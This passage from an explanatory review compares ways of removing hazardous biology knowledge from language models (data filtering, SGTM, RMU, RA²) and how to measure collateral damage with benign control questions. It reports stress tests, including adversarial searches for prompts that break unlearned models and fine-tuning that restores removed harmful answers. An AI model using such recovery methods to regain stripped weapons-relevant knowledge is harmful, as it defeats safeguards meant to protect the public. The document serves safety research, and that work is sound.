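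A net gain in the average score can hide a loss of biology knowledge. The average in the last column of the table combines MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading (PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag). The weak filter raised that average by 1.8 points. Nearly all of the rise came from LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, where the score went from 47.1% to 54.1%. That improvement is welcome, but it can't make up for lost biology knowledge.

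The MMLU column is more informative. The weak filter's score is almost the same as the unfiltered model's. The strong filter's is 1.7 points lower, and the obvious guess is that the loss is in biology. The numbers suggest that it is wider than that. With about 14,000 questions, a fall of 1.7 points is a loss of about 240 correct answers. The four life-science subjects that MMLU-No-Bio leaves out have 720 questions. If the unfiltered model scored about as well on them as on the rest of the test, a fall all the way to guessing would account for

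720 × (0.45 − 0.25) ≈ 144 answers

and the remaining 100 or so would have to come from other subjects. Medicine and nutrition are plausible candidates. The estimate is rough, because the model may have been better at biology than at other subjects, and repeated measurements vary: in another of the paper's tables, the same unfiltered model scores 45.7% on MMLU. It does suggest that the strong filter cost the model something outside biology as well as, presumably, within it.

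O'Brien and colleagues tried two further combinations of the filters, and the MMLU scores across all four suggest that the differences came from how the annealing text was filtered. The two models whose annealing text went through only the blocklist both scored 43.2%. The two whose annealing text also went through the classifier scored 43.9% and 44.8%. Filtering scientific papers more carefully therefore seems to preserve more general knowledge, although the 0.7-point gap could be noise because each combination had only one training run.

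The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. That model scored 45% on MMLU, only 20 points above chance, so a fall of 1.7 points is about a twelfth of the margin it had to lose. A stronger model would know much more specialised biology, and these results don't show how much of it the same filters would remove.

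### Medicine and chemistry as neighbours of biology

A smaller experiment gives a clearer picture of how damage from filtering depends on distance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. They used Wikipedia's own topic labels to divide the articles into three groups, and set aside 5,000 articles from each subject as test material:

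- the target, biology, which makes up 3.7% of the text
- related subjects, namely medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment
- general subjects, namely culture, geography, and history and society

Models this small do too badly on multiple-choice questions for accuracy to mean much, so Shilov and colleagues measured loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. A higher loss means worse prediction. They aimed for a high loss on biology and a low loss on everything else.

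They compared two filters with a method of their own. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter removed the related subjects too, because articles on medicine or chemistry often contain biology. (The names match those in *Deep Ignorance* only loosely, since the filters there differ in how they treat flagged documents.)

Their own method is Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It leaves all the articles in but confines what the model learns about biology to a small part of the network, which the researchers later switch off. In every layer of the model they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training then treats three kinds of article differently:

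1. On articles labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters change.
2. On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and every parameter can change.

When training ends, the researchers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. Because the full model exists until then, one training run can yield versions with and without biology. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the full version to trusted users, such as medical researchers.

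The curves show the losses, averaged over three runs. The table compares each method's final result with that of a model trained normally on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on related subjects | Loss on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Strict filter | Higher than with the weak filter | Highest of the three | Lower |
| SGTM | Highest of the three | Between the two filters | Slightly higher |

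The weak filter's results are the best evidence in this experiment for scoring nearby subjects separately. The filter removed no articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment, yet the model became worse at predicting them, presumably because training on biology helps a model predict text about medicine. The model also became better at predicting articles on culture and history, so a score for general subjects alone would have shown an improvement. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more text from other subjects in place of the removed biology.

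O'Brien and colleagues also kept the amount of training constant, so their filtered models trained on the remaining text slightly more than once. This repetition may also have offset some of the damage in the broad scores.

The strict filter did worst on the related subjects because it removed the articles about them, so its result measures how much the developer chose to give up rather than accidental damage. SGTM kept those articles and did better on the related subjects than the strict filter, while removing more biology knowledge from the model than either filter. However, it learned more slowly, and its loss on general subjects was what an ordinary model would reach with about 5% less computation.

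A high loss on biology could come from a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that the loss had risen across biology text generally. They also tested how quickly further training on biology would restore the knowledge. A model treated with RMU recovered in 50 steps, compared with 325 for the weakly filtered model and 350 for the SGTM and strictly filtered models. Part of SGTM's resistance might have reflected a slightly worse model overall, so they ran the same test on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the loss on general subjects equaled that of the SGTM model. By the later stages, the SGTM model recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model. This comparison applies the logic of a retain test to recovery speed by holding general ability constant.

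The method's main advantage is that it works despite bad labels. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment, where they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Even with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the parameters not reserved for Spanish learned only as much Spanish as they would have from normal training on 0.5% to 2% of that unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes them rather than the others. If the same holds for biology, a developer could leave borderline medical articles in the training text without teaching the model much of the biology in them, and the model's performance on related subjects would suffer less.

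This evidence bears only indirectly on removing weapons knowledge. The Wikipedia experiment targets all of biology, including the school and college biology that O'Brien and colleagues want to keep, and its nearest control is medicine. The results show that removing a subject also damages knowledge of closely related subjects, but they don't show whether a filter aimed at a small part of virology would spare the rest of biology. Biology's 3.7% share of the text is also probably larger than the share of truly hazardous material in ordinary training data, and Shilov and colleagues say that their models are too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

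### The objection that school biology is too easy

A benign-biology score can only reveal damage in the biology it covers. Of the 454 questions in MMLU-HSC-Bio, 310 are from high school biology. The facts they test appear in textbooks, encyclopedias and revision guides, so they would remain in the training data even if a filter removed every virology paper. The score might therefore stay steady while the model lost most of what a graduate student knows about viruses and the immune system.

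The filter's mistakes support this criticism. The examples O'Brien and colleagues give of wrongly removed papers cover subjects such as inflammation and lung transplant rejection. The blocklist includes "memory b cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". If a filter removes many such documents, the model will probably lose knowledge of immunology and clinical medicine, and high-school questions about photosynthesis or inheritance would not detect that loss.

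The small number of questions adds to the problem. A score near 45% on 454 questions has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, compared with 0.8 points for the whole of MMLU. If a filter lowered a model's benign biology score by three points, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. College biology scores fell little even under RMU, which does far more damage in neighboring subjects. The reported drops for Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral equal seven, seven and two answers out of 144.

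Defenders of the separate score can reasonably reply that everyone agrees a model should keep school and college biology, so there is no need to argue about whether knowledge lost there was dangerous. An easy control also helps identify imprecise methods. SSD, for instance, cut Zephyr's college biology score from 68.1% to 46.5%.

The reply justifies keeping school biology as a minimum, but a steady score on it is weak evidence that specialised biology closer to the hazardous material has survived. A subject's closeness to that material probably matters more than how advanced it is, because the Zephyr results show severe damage even to introductory virology. Virology and medical genetics together have 266 questions in MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably left them out of the benign control, because a fall there would mix intended removal with collateral damage. But when both controls leave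 them out, nobody measures the loss. Reporting them as a third score, with a warning that part of any fall is intended, would need no new questions and would cover the subjects where the damage is likely to be worst.

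## The case for control questions close to the hazard

O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their benign controls because it overlaps with the hazard. Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from this overlap and want harmless questions as close to the removed material as possible. They argue that a control question is informative only if a careless removal method would make the model get it wrong. Almost any method that leaves a model able to write coherent text will also leave it able to answer a question about medieval kings, so careful and careless methods get the same score and the developer can't use that score to choose between them. They criticize papers such as Pan and Wang's for this reason, because those papers use the overall MMLU score as the control.

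### Nearby topics and passing mentions

A harmless question can be close to the hazard because of its topic. Here is an invented example:

> Why do doctors recommend a new influenza vaccine every year, when childhood measles vaccination protects most people for life?

To answer the question, a model has to know that influenza viruses change quickly and the measles virus does not. This is ordinary virology, but a careless attempt to remove hazardous knowledge could easily remove it too.

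A question can also be about something else entirely and merely mention a term from the removed domain:

> A museum sells 240 tickets, at £5 each, for an exhibition on the history of smallpox. How much money does it take?

The answer is £1,200, and working it out requires no biology. If an unlearned model gets this wrong but gets the same sum right for an exhibition of Roman coins, it can still do the arithmetic, and the word "smallpox" caused the error.

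Both failures would annoy a user, but they point to different faults. Failing the vaccine question suggests that the model has lost harmless knowledge of virology, whereas failing the museum question suggests that the removal method is responding to particular words. Papers often call both kinds of question "adjacent" or "overlapping", so it is worth checking which kind a test contains.

### Does damage fall with distance?

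The argument for near controls depends on damage being worst next to the target. *PreUnlearn* tested this on Wikipedia articles, not on hazardous biology. The researchers sorted passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They used three methods to remove each set separately from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

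Gradient ascent, one of the three methods, trains the model to give the forget text a lower probability. It raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on passages about the other nine topics. For every combination of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on the other topics, though the other two methods did far less damage.

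A multiple-choice check gives weaker support for using control questions close to the hazard. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 points on questions about the same topic and 2.9 points on questions about other topics. The 0.7-point gap between the last two groups is small, and the check covers only one method on one model.

The researchers also tried to predict the damage before running any removal. They expressed it as a ratio:

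damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on control text) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on forget text)

A ratio of 0 means no damage on the control text, and 1 means as much damage as on the target. For Llama, the average rises under gradient ascent give ratios of about 0.8 for control text on the same topic and 0.5 for other topics, so gradient ascent is a very blunt method. Simple statistical models estimated the ratio from 80 features of the two sets of text. The most useful feature was the distance between the sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and damage was smaller when this distance was greater.

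It is unclear how well the prediction works. For one of the three methods, the paper's discussion gives rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage, but a table that appears to describe the same evaluation on Llama gives 0.59. Even a correlation of 0.59 would help a developer decide where to put control questions before spending money on a removal. But the researchers did not test RMU, and they warn that methods of its kind may behave differently.

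Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found a similar pattern with facts about famous people. Unlearning did more damage to harmless facts that were closer to the forget set in the model's internal representations. The model's score on questions about neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 67.7 or 71.1, depending on the training algorithm. Its score on MMLU, a broad test, stayed within 0.3 points of the original 63.3, so MMLU alone would not have revealed this damage. RMU left the same pattern in virology, but a critic could argue that some of the lost virology knowledge was better gone. That argument is harder to make for the neighbouring facts in a test of famous people.

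### Knowledge holes near WMDP-Bio

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from biology. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set. The last condition is meant to exclude knowledge that the developer intended to remove.

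They looked for holes in the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released. They built one set of prompts without consulting that model:

1. They sampled 200 texts from the biology forget corpus and extracted five keywords from each.
2. A language model wrote a harmless open-ended question around each keyword, which gave 1,000 questions.
3. Another model, GPT-4o mini, discarded any question that was invalid or that a forget text might answer. Only 105 were left.

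A judge model then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 7.8 on the 105 questions, and the RMU version averaged 4.5. The judge gave 45.7% of the RMU version's answers a 1, which usually means that the answer was gibberish or broke off. For example, the RMU version could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences. The same model looked fine on MMLU and MT-Bench, as it had in Li and colleagues' own tests.

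The average of 4.5 suggests a moderate decline in quality, but the two published figures imply something else. If 48 of the 105 answers scored 1, the other 57 must have averaged

(105 × 4.495 − 48) ÷ 57 ≈ 7.4

which is close to the original 7.8. On most of these questions, then, the model either collapsed or answered nearly as well as before. This fits RMU's design, which is meant to disrupt only text that resembles the hazardous papers.

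The paper's 98.7% figure, the one people are most likely to remember, needs careful interpretation because it comes from a second set of prompts that Ko and colleagues found by searching for failures. They trained another language model to write questions and rewarded it most when the RMU model replied with gibberish. They kept only the questions that earned the maximum reward, then removed invalid ones and near-duplicates, which left 75. Nearly all of these got the lowest score because they had been selected for making the model fail.

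Critics can fairly say that a set of near controls overstates typical loss. The set shows that the model fails on dozens of distinct harmless questions, which is useful to a developer who wants to fix it, but it doesn't measure how often a user would meet such a question. The 105 keyword questions are much better evidence about that, because Ko and colleagues wrote them before seeing any failures. With so few questions, the true failure rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The rate would be lower for biology questions in general, because all 105 were based on keywords from the forget corpus.

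(The paper's introduction also gives 75.2% for questions near the removed material. That figure is from a separate experiment, in which a different method removed text about drug abuse, weapons and banned substances.)

Ko and colleagues designed their search for failures to reach topics unrelated to the hazard. For RMU, only 359 of 1,627 questions passed the filter, compared with more than 1,100 for each of the other three methods they tested, and the final set was close in meaning to the keyword questions. They suggest that RMU mostly damages specialised material near the hazard, so the search kept returning there. The RMU forget corpus also contains a lot of ordinary biomedical text, which would make the filter stricter.

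A developer can avoid the selection problem by fixing the questions in advance. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the idea to models that handle images as well as text, uses hand-constructed prompts. This takes more effort and will miss failures nobody thought of, but the resulting percentage is easier to interpret.

### Harmless questions that mention the hazard

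Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, concentrate on passing mentions. They define forget-adjacent utility as a model's accuracy on harmless questions after the prompt has moved towards the removed domain. The correct answer stays the same, so any extra loss must come from the added words. They measure it in three ways, all with ordinary MMLU questions:

- They replace one wrong answer with a term from the hazardous domain. In their example, a question about scar tissue has the name of the COVID-19 virus as one of its options.
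- They put a WMDP question in front of the MMLU question and score only the answer to the MMLU question.
- They put a short label in front of the question, either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk", and report accuracy with the second label.

The researchers used several methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, including RMU-LAT, a variant of RMU that adds adversarial training, and RA², their own method. They averaged each result over ten runs.

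| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Hazard term among the options | After a WMDP question | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% | 53.1% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 50.2% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% | 42.3% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 56.7% |

RMU costs 1.6 points on ordinary MMLU. But if a WMDP question comes first, the RMU model does little better than guessing on whatever follows, including algebra and accounting. The short label does far less harm, lowering RMU's score by only three points relative to the untreated model. The untreated model itself does slightly better with a hazard term among the options than on plain MMLU, presumably because a virus is an easy answer to rule out in most subjects. (The standard deviations printed for RMU-LAT match those of another method exactly in seven of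 eight columns, which looks like a copying error, so its margins are uncertain.)

RA² does better because it doesn't send the activations for hazardous text to a random point, as RMU does. It works as follows:

1. It runs Wikipedia text through the model and stores 5,000 of the resulting activations as "anchors".
2. For each token of hazardous text, it finds the three nearest anchors and gives the closest one the most weight.
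3. It changes the model's weights to turn the token's activation towards those anchors.
4. One layer higher, it penalises any change in the activations for harmless text, as RMU does.

The later layers then receive something that resembles ordinary text and can carry on from there.

Ling and colleagues checked this explanation by reversing the direction, so that training pushed hazardous text away from the anchors with the same strength. The version trained towards the anchors scored 31.9% on WMDP-Bio and 56.8% on MMLU, and the version trained away from them scored 31.3% and 57.2%. A developer who had only those scores would call the two versions equivalent, or slightly prefer the second. With a hazard term among the options, the first scored 57.2% and the second 24.9%. This is the paper's best evidence for near controls, because the two standard tests could not distinguish a fairly robust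 model from one that a single word could reduce to guessing.

The advantage of RA² is smaller on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. RMU lowered that model's MMLU score from 72.9% to 57.3%, so serious damage was already visible in the broad score. After a WMDP question, the RMU version scored 44.5% and the RA² version 50.6%, compared with 73.0% for the untreated model. RA² lost almost half of the model's margin over chance in that test.

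Despite its name, forget-adjacent utility measures little nearby biology, because most of the scored questions come from subjects such as law, accounting and mathematics. The main comparison has no separate score for virology, so it can't show whether RA² preserves or destroys introductory virology. A model can also fail a question without having lost the knowledge. When Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model which pigment makes plants green, it answered correctly, but it produced nonsense when they put a note about a biosecurity review before the question. A biosafety officer who pastes a policy document into a prompt would run into this problem, but a student with a plain question about vaccines might not.

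Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built *BLUR*, a benchmark for overlap between forget and retain material, with versions for four existing tests, including WMDP. For WMDP, they rewrote the biology and chemistry questions in open-ended form and joined each to a random question from a pool of 713 on seven college subjects, from astronomy to sociology. They checked how much of the original model's answer to the college question reappeared in the unlearned model's reply. For all five unlearning methods they tried, that share was more than two-thirds lower when the hazard question was present. With SCRUB, for example, it fell from 33% to 10%.

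That comparison lacks a baseline, because Hu and colleagues do not report how much the untreated model's answers change when it gets two questions at once. Any model will probably word each answer differently or keep it shorter in that case, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with unlearning. Ling and colleagues did test the untreated model with a WMDP question in front, and it lost only about two points, which makes their result easier to trust.

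BLUR also includes a version of the test with a hazard term among the MMLU options. RMU's accuracy dropped from 61% to 50%, while scores for gradient ascent, SCRUB and a third method, NPO, changed by less than two points. Hu and colleagues suggest that those three make hazard terms improbable as output, which helps the model reject them as answers. This weakness seems to be limited to methods that disrupt a model's activations, so a developer using another method may learn little by testing for it.

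Most of the overlap in BLUR is in the prompt, not the topic. For the part about famous people, Hu and colleagues replaced an existing collection of neighbouring questions with new ones on unrelated subjects, because they could not be sure that a correct removal would leave answers to the neighbouring questions unchanged. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it excludes the questions that advocates of topical closeness most want to ask.

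### Training on nearby text

Training on more harmless text from near the target, an obvious remedy if damage is worst there, weakened the removal of hazardous knowledge when Li and colleagues tried it with RMU. Later experiments, most of them outside biology, had better results with some methods and worse results with others.

Xu and colleagues kept the same retain training set but sampled its nearest items more often. They ranked the items by distance from the forget set and gave each one a weight:

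sampling weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank ÷ n)

Here n is the number of nearby items that get extra attention and β is the maximum boost. With β = 2 and n = 200, for example, training would use the nearest item almost three times as often as a distant one, and the hundredth-nearest twice as often. Adding this step raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The untreated model scored 87.6 on these facts, so the extra sampling recovered about a quarter of the lost score. Scores for the target knowledge, where lower is better, barely changed (24.0 to 23.7, and 22.1 to 22.6).

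Retain text that resembles the forget text can also slightly weaken a model's general language ability. *RapidUn* (2025), which weights training examples by their estimated influence, includes a test outside biology that varies the similarity between the two. As similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75, perplexity on clean text (lower is better) rose from 45.2 to 48.5 with the baseline method, but only from 44.4 to 45.1 with RapidUn's weighting.

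Trying to repair a model after the removal has also brought back harmful answers. Ko and colleagues took the model from which they had removed text about drugs and weapons and trained it further on the harmless prompts it now failed. One version of this training raised the average score on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original model's, though the model had trained on those same questions. It also brought back harmful answers for 10% of the forget prompts. A second version, which trained the model to match the original's output probabilities, also restored the harmless answers but brought back harmful ones for 90% of the forget prompts.

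They then added the failed prompts to the retain set and ran the removal again from the start. The harmful answers did not return, but the repair was unstable. Over three rounds, the average on the keyword questions was 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and each round caused new failures elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues measured the risk for WMDP by further training unlearned models on harmless text with three levels of relatedness to the hazard. They scored how much of the original model's answers to the hazard questions reappeared.

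| Method | Before further training | Meaningless filler text | General college biology | Text related to the hazard, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 12% | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| NPO | 8% | 15% | 17% | 26% |
| SCRUB | 21% | 24% | 26% | 28% |

Training on college biology restored only one or two points more than training on meaningless filler, so a developer could do it afterwards at fairly little extra risk, at least with these three methods (RMU was not among them). Some of the gain in every column is probably restored fluency rather than knowledge, since the models treated with gradient ascent and NPO were producing badly broken text beforehand. Text closer to the hazard restored considerably more under gradient ascent and NPO, and is also the most likely to repair knowledge of the neighbouring virology.

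Training on nearby text can repair the damage, bring back the target, or both. It seems safest when removal of the target continues at the same time, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but Li and colleagues also trained on both kinds of text together and still had trouble. Facts about two different people may be easier to separate than two areas of virology. Testing Xu and colleagues' sampling method on WMDP-Bio would show whether it works for biology, but they have not reported such a test.

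### Controls that are too close

The best control would be a set with one matched benign question for each WMDP-Bio question, but no such set appears to be publicly available. The third test in *RA²* comes in pairs, but each pair is the same MMLU question with two different labels. BLUR joins each hazard question to a college question chosen at random.

One reason is the cost of having experts write and check more than a thousand questions. A smaller matched set would still be useful. A score on 300 questions would have a margin of error of about six points, small enough to detect losses as large as those RMU caused in virology.

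A harder problem is that a closely matched control question may itself be hazardous. Li and colleagues withheld some biology questions as too sensitive, even though those questions were meant to be safe stand-ins for more dangerous material. An expert who writes benign partners for WMDP-Bio covers the same subject matter and could make the same mistake. Ko and colleagues' filter rejected almost nine in ten of the keyword questions, which also shows how little room there is for questions that are close to the hazard but benign. Many of the rejected questions, though, probably failed only because the forget corpus contains so much ordinary science.

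Some questions are not clearly benign or hazardous. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. This is an ordinary medical question, but the drug is botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. If an unlearned model can't answer it, readers will disagree about whether that is collateral damage or successful removal.

A usable rule for such cases, from Ling and colleagues, is that an answer is benign if it neither conveys the knowledge chosen for removal nor helps someone infer or find it. The Botox question is benign by that rule, because knowing whether a licensed drug helps with migraine is no use to an attacker. Applying the rule to advanced virology takes expert judgement, and experts should make those judgements before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, a developer who sees a bad score can decide that the lost knowledge was dangerous.

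Questions that mention a hazard only in passing, such as a sum about ticket prices for an exhibition about a dangerous pathogen, are safe to publish. That probably helps explain why recent tests rely on them so heavily, but this reliance leaves harmless virology largely untested. For questions on nearby topics, developers could publish only the scores, as Li and colleagues did with their withheld questions. Outsiders could not check the questions, but they would at least see a score for the area where the damage is likely to be worst.

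## The case that hazardous and general biology cannot be cleanly separated

A control question close to the hazard is useful only if someone has judged it benign, and people disagree about which questions are benign in much of virology. Sceptics also doubt that any control, broad or narrow, can confirm that a removal method has taken out all the dangerous knowledge and kept all the harmless knowledge.

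People who argue that hazardous and general biology cannot be cleanly separated give two reasons. The first is that people would disagree about which facts a model should lose, even if it stored each fact separately. The second is that even if everyone agreed on a list, the model might store those facts in the same place as facts it should keep.

### Vaccines, gene therapy and misuse

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an article from the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, calls virology "intrinsically dual-use". Good AI assistance could speed up research on vaccines and antivirals, but it could also make viruses easier to misuse. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes the same point about people, noting that someone with a doctorate in virology could use that expertise to make a weapon. Vaccine developers need to know how a virus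 enters cells, how it changes and how the immune system recognises it, and much of that knowledge would also interest someone who wanted to do harm.

Several people from SecureBio helped write WMDP, so the team knew the problem of separating hazardous from general biology well. They dealt with it topic by topic, and their decisions are easiest to compare for viral vectors, defensive knowledge and chemistry.

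Viral vectors, which are viruses altered to carry genetic material into cells, account for 228 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues accept that research on vectors has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but they included it because they believe that wide public access to this information would bring little value and could do harm. This judgement about who is likely to ask is open to challenge. Some COVID-19 vaccines and approved gene therapies for inherited blindness use viral vectors, so patients and their doctors have ordinary reasons to ask about them. Most of these people would never need the specialised facts in WMDP-Bio, but a method like RMU acts on any text that resembles the forget set, so it may also impair the model's ability to give the simpler explanations they do need.

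Li and colleagues were more cautious with defensive knowledge and mostly left it out. They regard some biology as mainly offensive, so they think WMDP-Bio may be a more useful guide to what knowledge to remove than the cybersecurity questions are. But their example, the history of weapons programmes, is an easy case. Viral vectors and dual-use virology are harder, and together they supply 456 questions, more than a third of WMDP-Bio. Other questions cover assays for measuring a virus's characteristics, and vaccine developers rely on those assays too.

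Li and colleagues made the opposite choice for chemistry. They wrote 408 questions on chemical weapons and explosives but did not remove that knowledge from any model, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The mix of questions suggests a reason for their doubt, since the largest category, with 127 questions, is "general knowledge", which covers the basic science of the materials and their properties.

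One likely reason the same weighing of costs and benefits came out differently for virology is that Li and colleagues were most worried about agents that can spread from person to person, which at worst could cause a pandemic. That is a good reason to accept more collateral damage in biology than in chemistry, but it doesn't make the damage any smaller. A developer who accepts the damage should still report what the model lost.

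### Leaving virology out of the control

Two teams that both use WMDP-Bio classify MMLU's 166 virology questions differently. Li and colleagues treat the loss of introductory virology knowledge as a fault in RMU, while O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their benign controls because it overlaps too much with hazardous knowledge. WMDP's three levels don't resolve the disagreement, because they put general biology at the bottom and expert-level virology in the middle, and introductory virology has no obvious place. More data wouldn't resolve it either, because the teams disagree about what a model ought to know.

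Whether the benign control includes virology has a large effect on the score. On a control of 310 college biology and virology questions, RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's score from 59.7% to 43.2%, a loss of more than 16 points. Without virology, the loss is only 5 points. Someone who thinks a public model shouldn't know virology would count the lost virology answers as a success.

Leaving virology out affects the published score in the same way as deciding that the loss didn't matter, even though it may look neutral. The developer has assumed an answer to the dispute, and a reader who sees only the final score can't see that.

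Other tests make a similar but less obvious assumption by letting the forget set, or a list of keywords based on the same topics, define what is hazardous. When Li and colleagues collected general-biology papers, they left out any that contained keywords for the hazardous topics. Ko and colleagues counted a question as collateral damage only if no text in the forget set might answer it. A harmless fact can therefore be classed as hazardous because it appeared in a paper that also supplied a worrying question.

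The hazard questions have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP-Bio as a test of "biothreat-related yet harmless knowledge". A drop in a model's hazard score therefore shows only that the model has lost knowledge that experts were willing to publish. That loss counts as a success because the questions are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues used 122 withheld biology questions to test whether that substitution works. Zephyr-7B's score on these questions fell along with its score on the public ones, from roughly 64% to roughly 31%. RMU had trained on papers, not on questions from either set, so the removal had generalised to more sensitive knowledge than the public questions cover.

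With 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, which is small compared with a fall of more than 30. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, still cautions that a lower WMDP score is only a proxy and does not show complete or robust removal.

The check does not measure specificity, because it includes no benign questions. A method that wrecked the whole model, or erased all of virology or all of biology, would also bring the scores on both hazardous sets down to 25%. To test specificity, Li and colleagues would have needed a third set of equally specialised but harmless questions, for example on viruses that infect only plants. If scores had fallen on the two hazardous sets but held on this one, that would have been evidence that the removal was both general and specific.

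Sceptics see the good result on the withheld questions as a warning. WMDP removes knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge and relies on the removal spreading to the dangerous knowledge itself. But harmless virology is also closely related to what WMDP removes, and nothing in the method limits the spread to dangerous knowledge.

RMU took Zephyr's score on introductory virology down to chance. A defender of the method could reply that a model could lose an advanced technique and keep the introductory virology behind it, because the introductory material doesn't depend on the technique. That one-way dependence is true of how people learn the subject, and a more careful method than RMU might exploit it.

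### Measuring the effect of entanglement

Researchers call two kinds of knowledge entangled when a model uses shared structure to represent them. Most evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage has been indirect. For instance, Li and colleagues removed physics knowledge from Zephyr-7B and used mathematics as the neighbouring control. They had chosen physics as one of three subjects that were relatively separate from the rest of MMLU. The mathematics score still fell from 34.6% to 29.2%, losing more than half of its small margin over guessing. Shared knowledge is an obvious explanation, but physics differs from other subjects in many ways that might also have contributed to the drop.

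Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the removal methods the same and changed only the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which steers biology into a small reserved part of the network. They trained one model normally and used masking on the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they did not switch off the reserved part at the end, so all six models retained their biology knowledge.

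They then checked that the models really differed:

1. They took 1,024 passages from each of three groups of articles: biology; related subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment); and everything else.
2. For each passage, they averaged the activations in the model's last layer to get a single point.
3. They measured how far apart the groups of points were, using three standard statistics. One of these compares the spread within each group to the distance between the groups.

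More masking separated biology further from the other two groups on all three statistics. The biggest jump was between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models fall into two clusters, one more entangled and one less.

Finally, they used three methods to remove biology from every model, running each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. They compared the models at the point where each model's loss on biology articles had risen by 0.4, meaning it gave the correct next word or word fragment about a third less probability than before. The retain cost is how much the loss on unrelated articles had risen by that point.

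| Method | How it removes biology | Retain cost in the least entangled models | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less probable, starting with what the model predicts most confidently | About 4 times lower than in the normally trained model | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the model's weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars | Slightly lower, with overlapping error bars |
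| RMU | Disrupts activations on biology text | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

This is the best available evidence that shared structure is a cause of collateral damage. The result for weight divergence may be weak because that method's formula doesn't use the biology text, so the way the model stores biology may affect it less. One exception in the RMU results is that the model with 20% masking did about as well as the less entangled cluster.

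Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge some limits of the experiment. They could not change entanglement alone, because masking alters how the whole model trains and may have changed other properties too. There was also only one model at each level of masking, so the five seeds show how much the removal varies, but not how much a second model trained the same way would differ from the first.

The result is harder to apply to weapons knowledge because, as in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the models are tiny and the target was all of biology. Subjects might share more or less structure in a larger model. A developer who wants to remove a small part of virology also has to separate it from the rest of virology, which is much closer to it than biology is to history. The nearest comparison in the experiment is the damage to medicine, chemistry and the environment, where RMU showed no clear pattern.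 Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's effects on those subjects were too small for them to detect an order. The experiment shows that removal does more damage to other knowledge when the subjects are entangled, but not how entangled hazardous and ordinary virology are in a model that people use.

The result also gives some support to opponents of the sceptical view, because it shows that entanglement depends partly on training. A developer could try to keep hazardous virology separate from the start and remove it more easily later. But selective gradient masking needs labels, so although better training might reduce entanglement, the developer would first have to settle the dispute over which virology articles count as hazardous.

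### Do hazard scores just track general ability?

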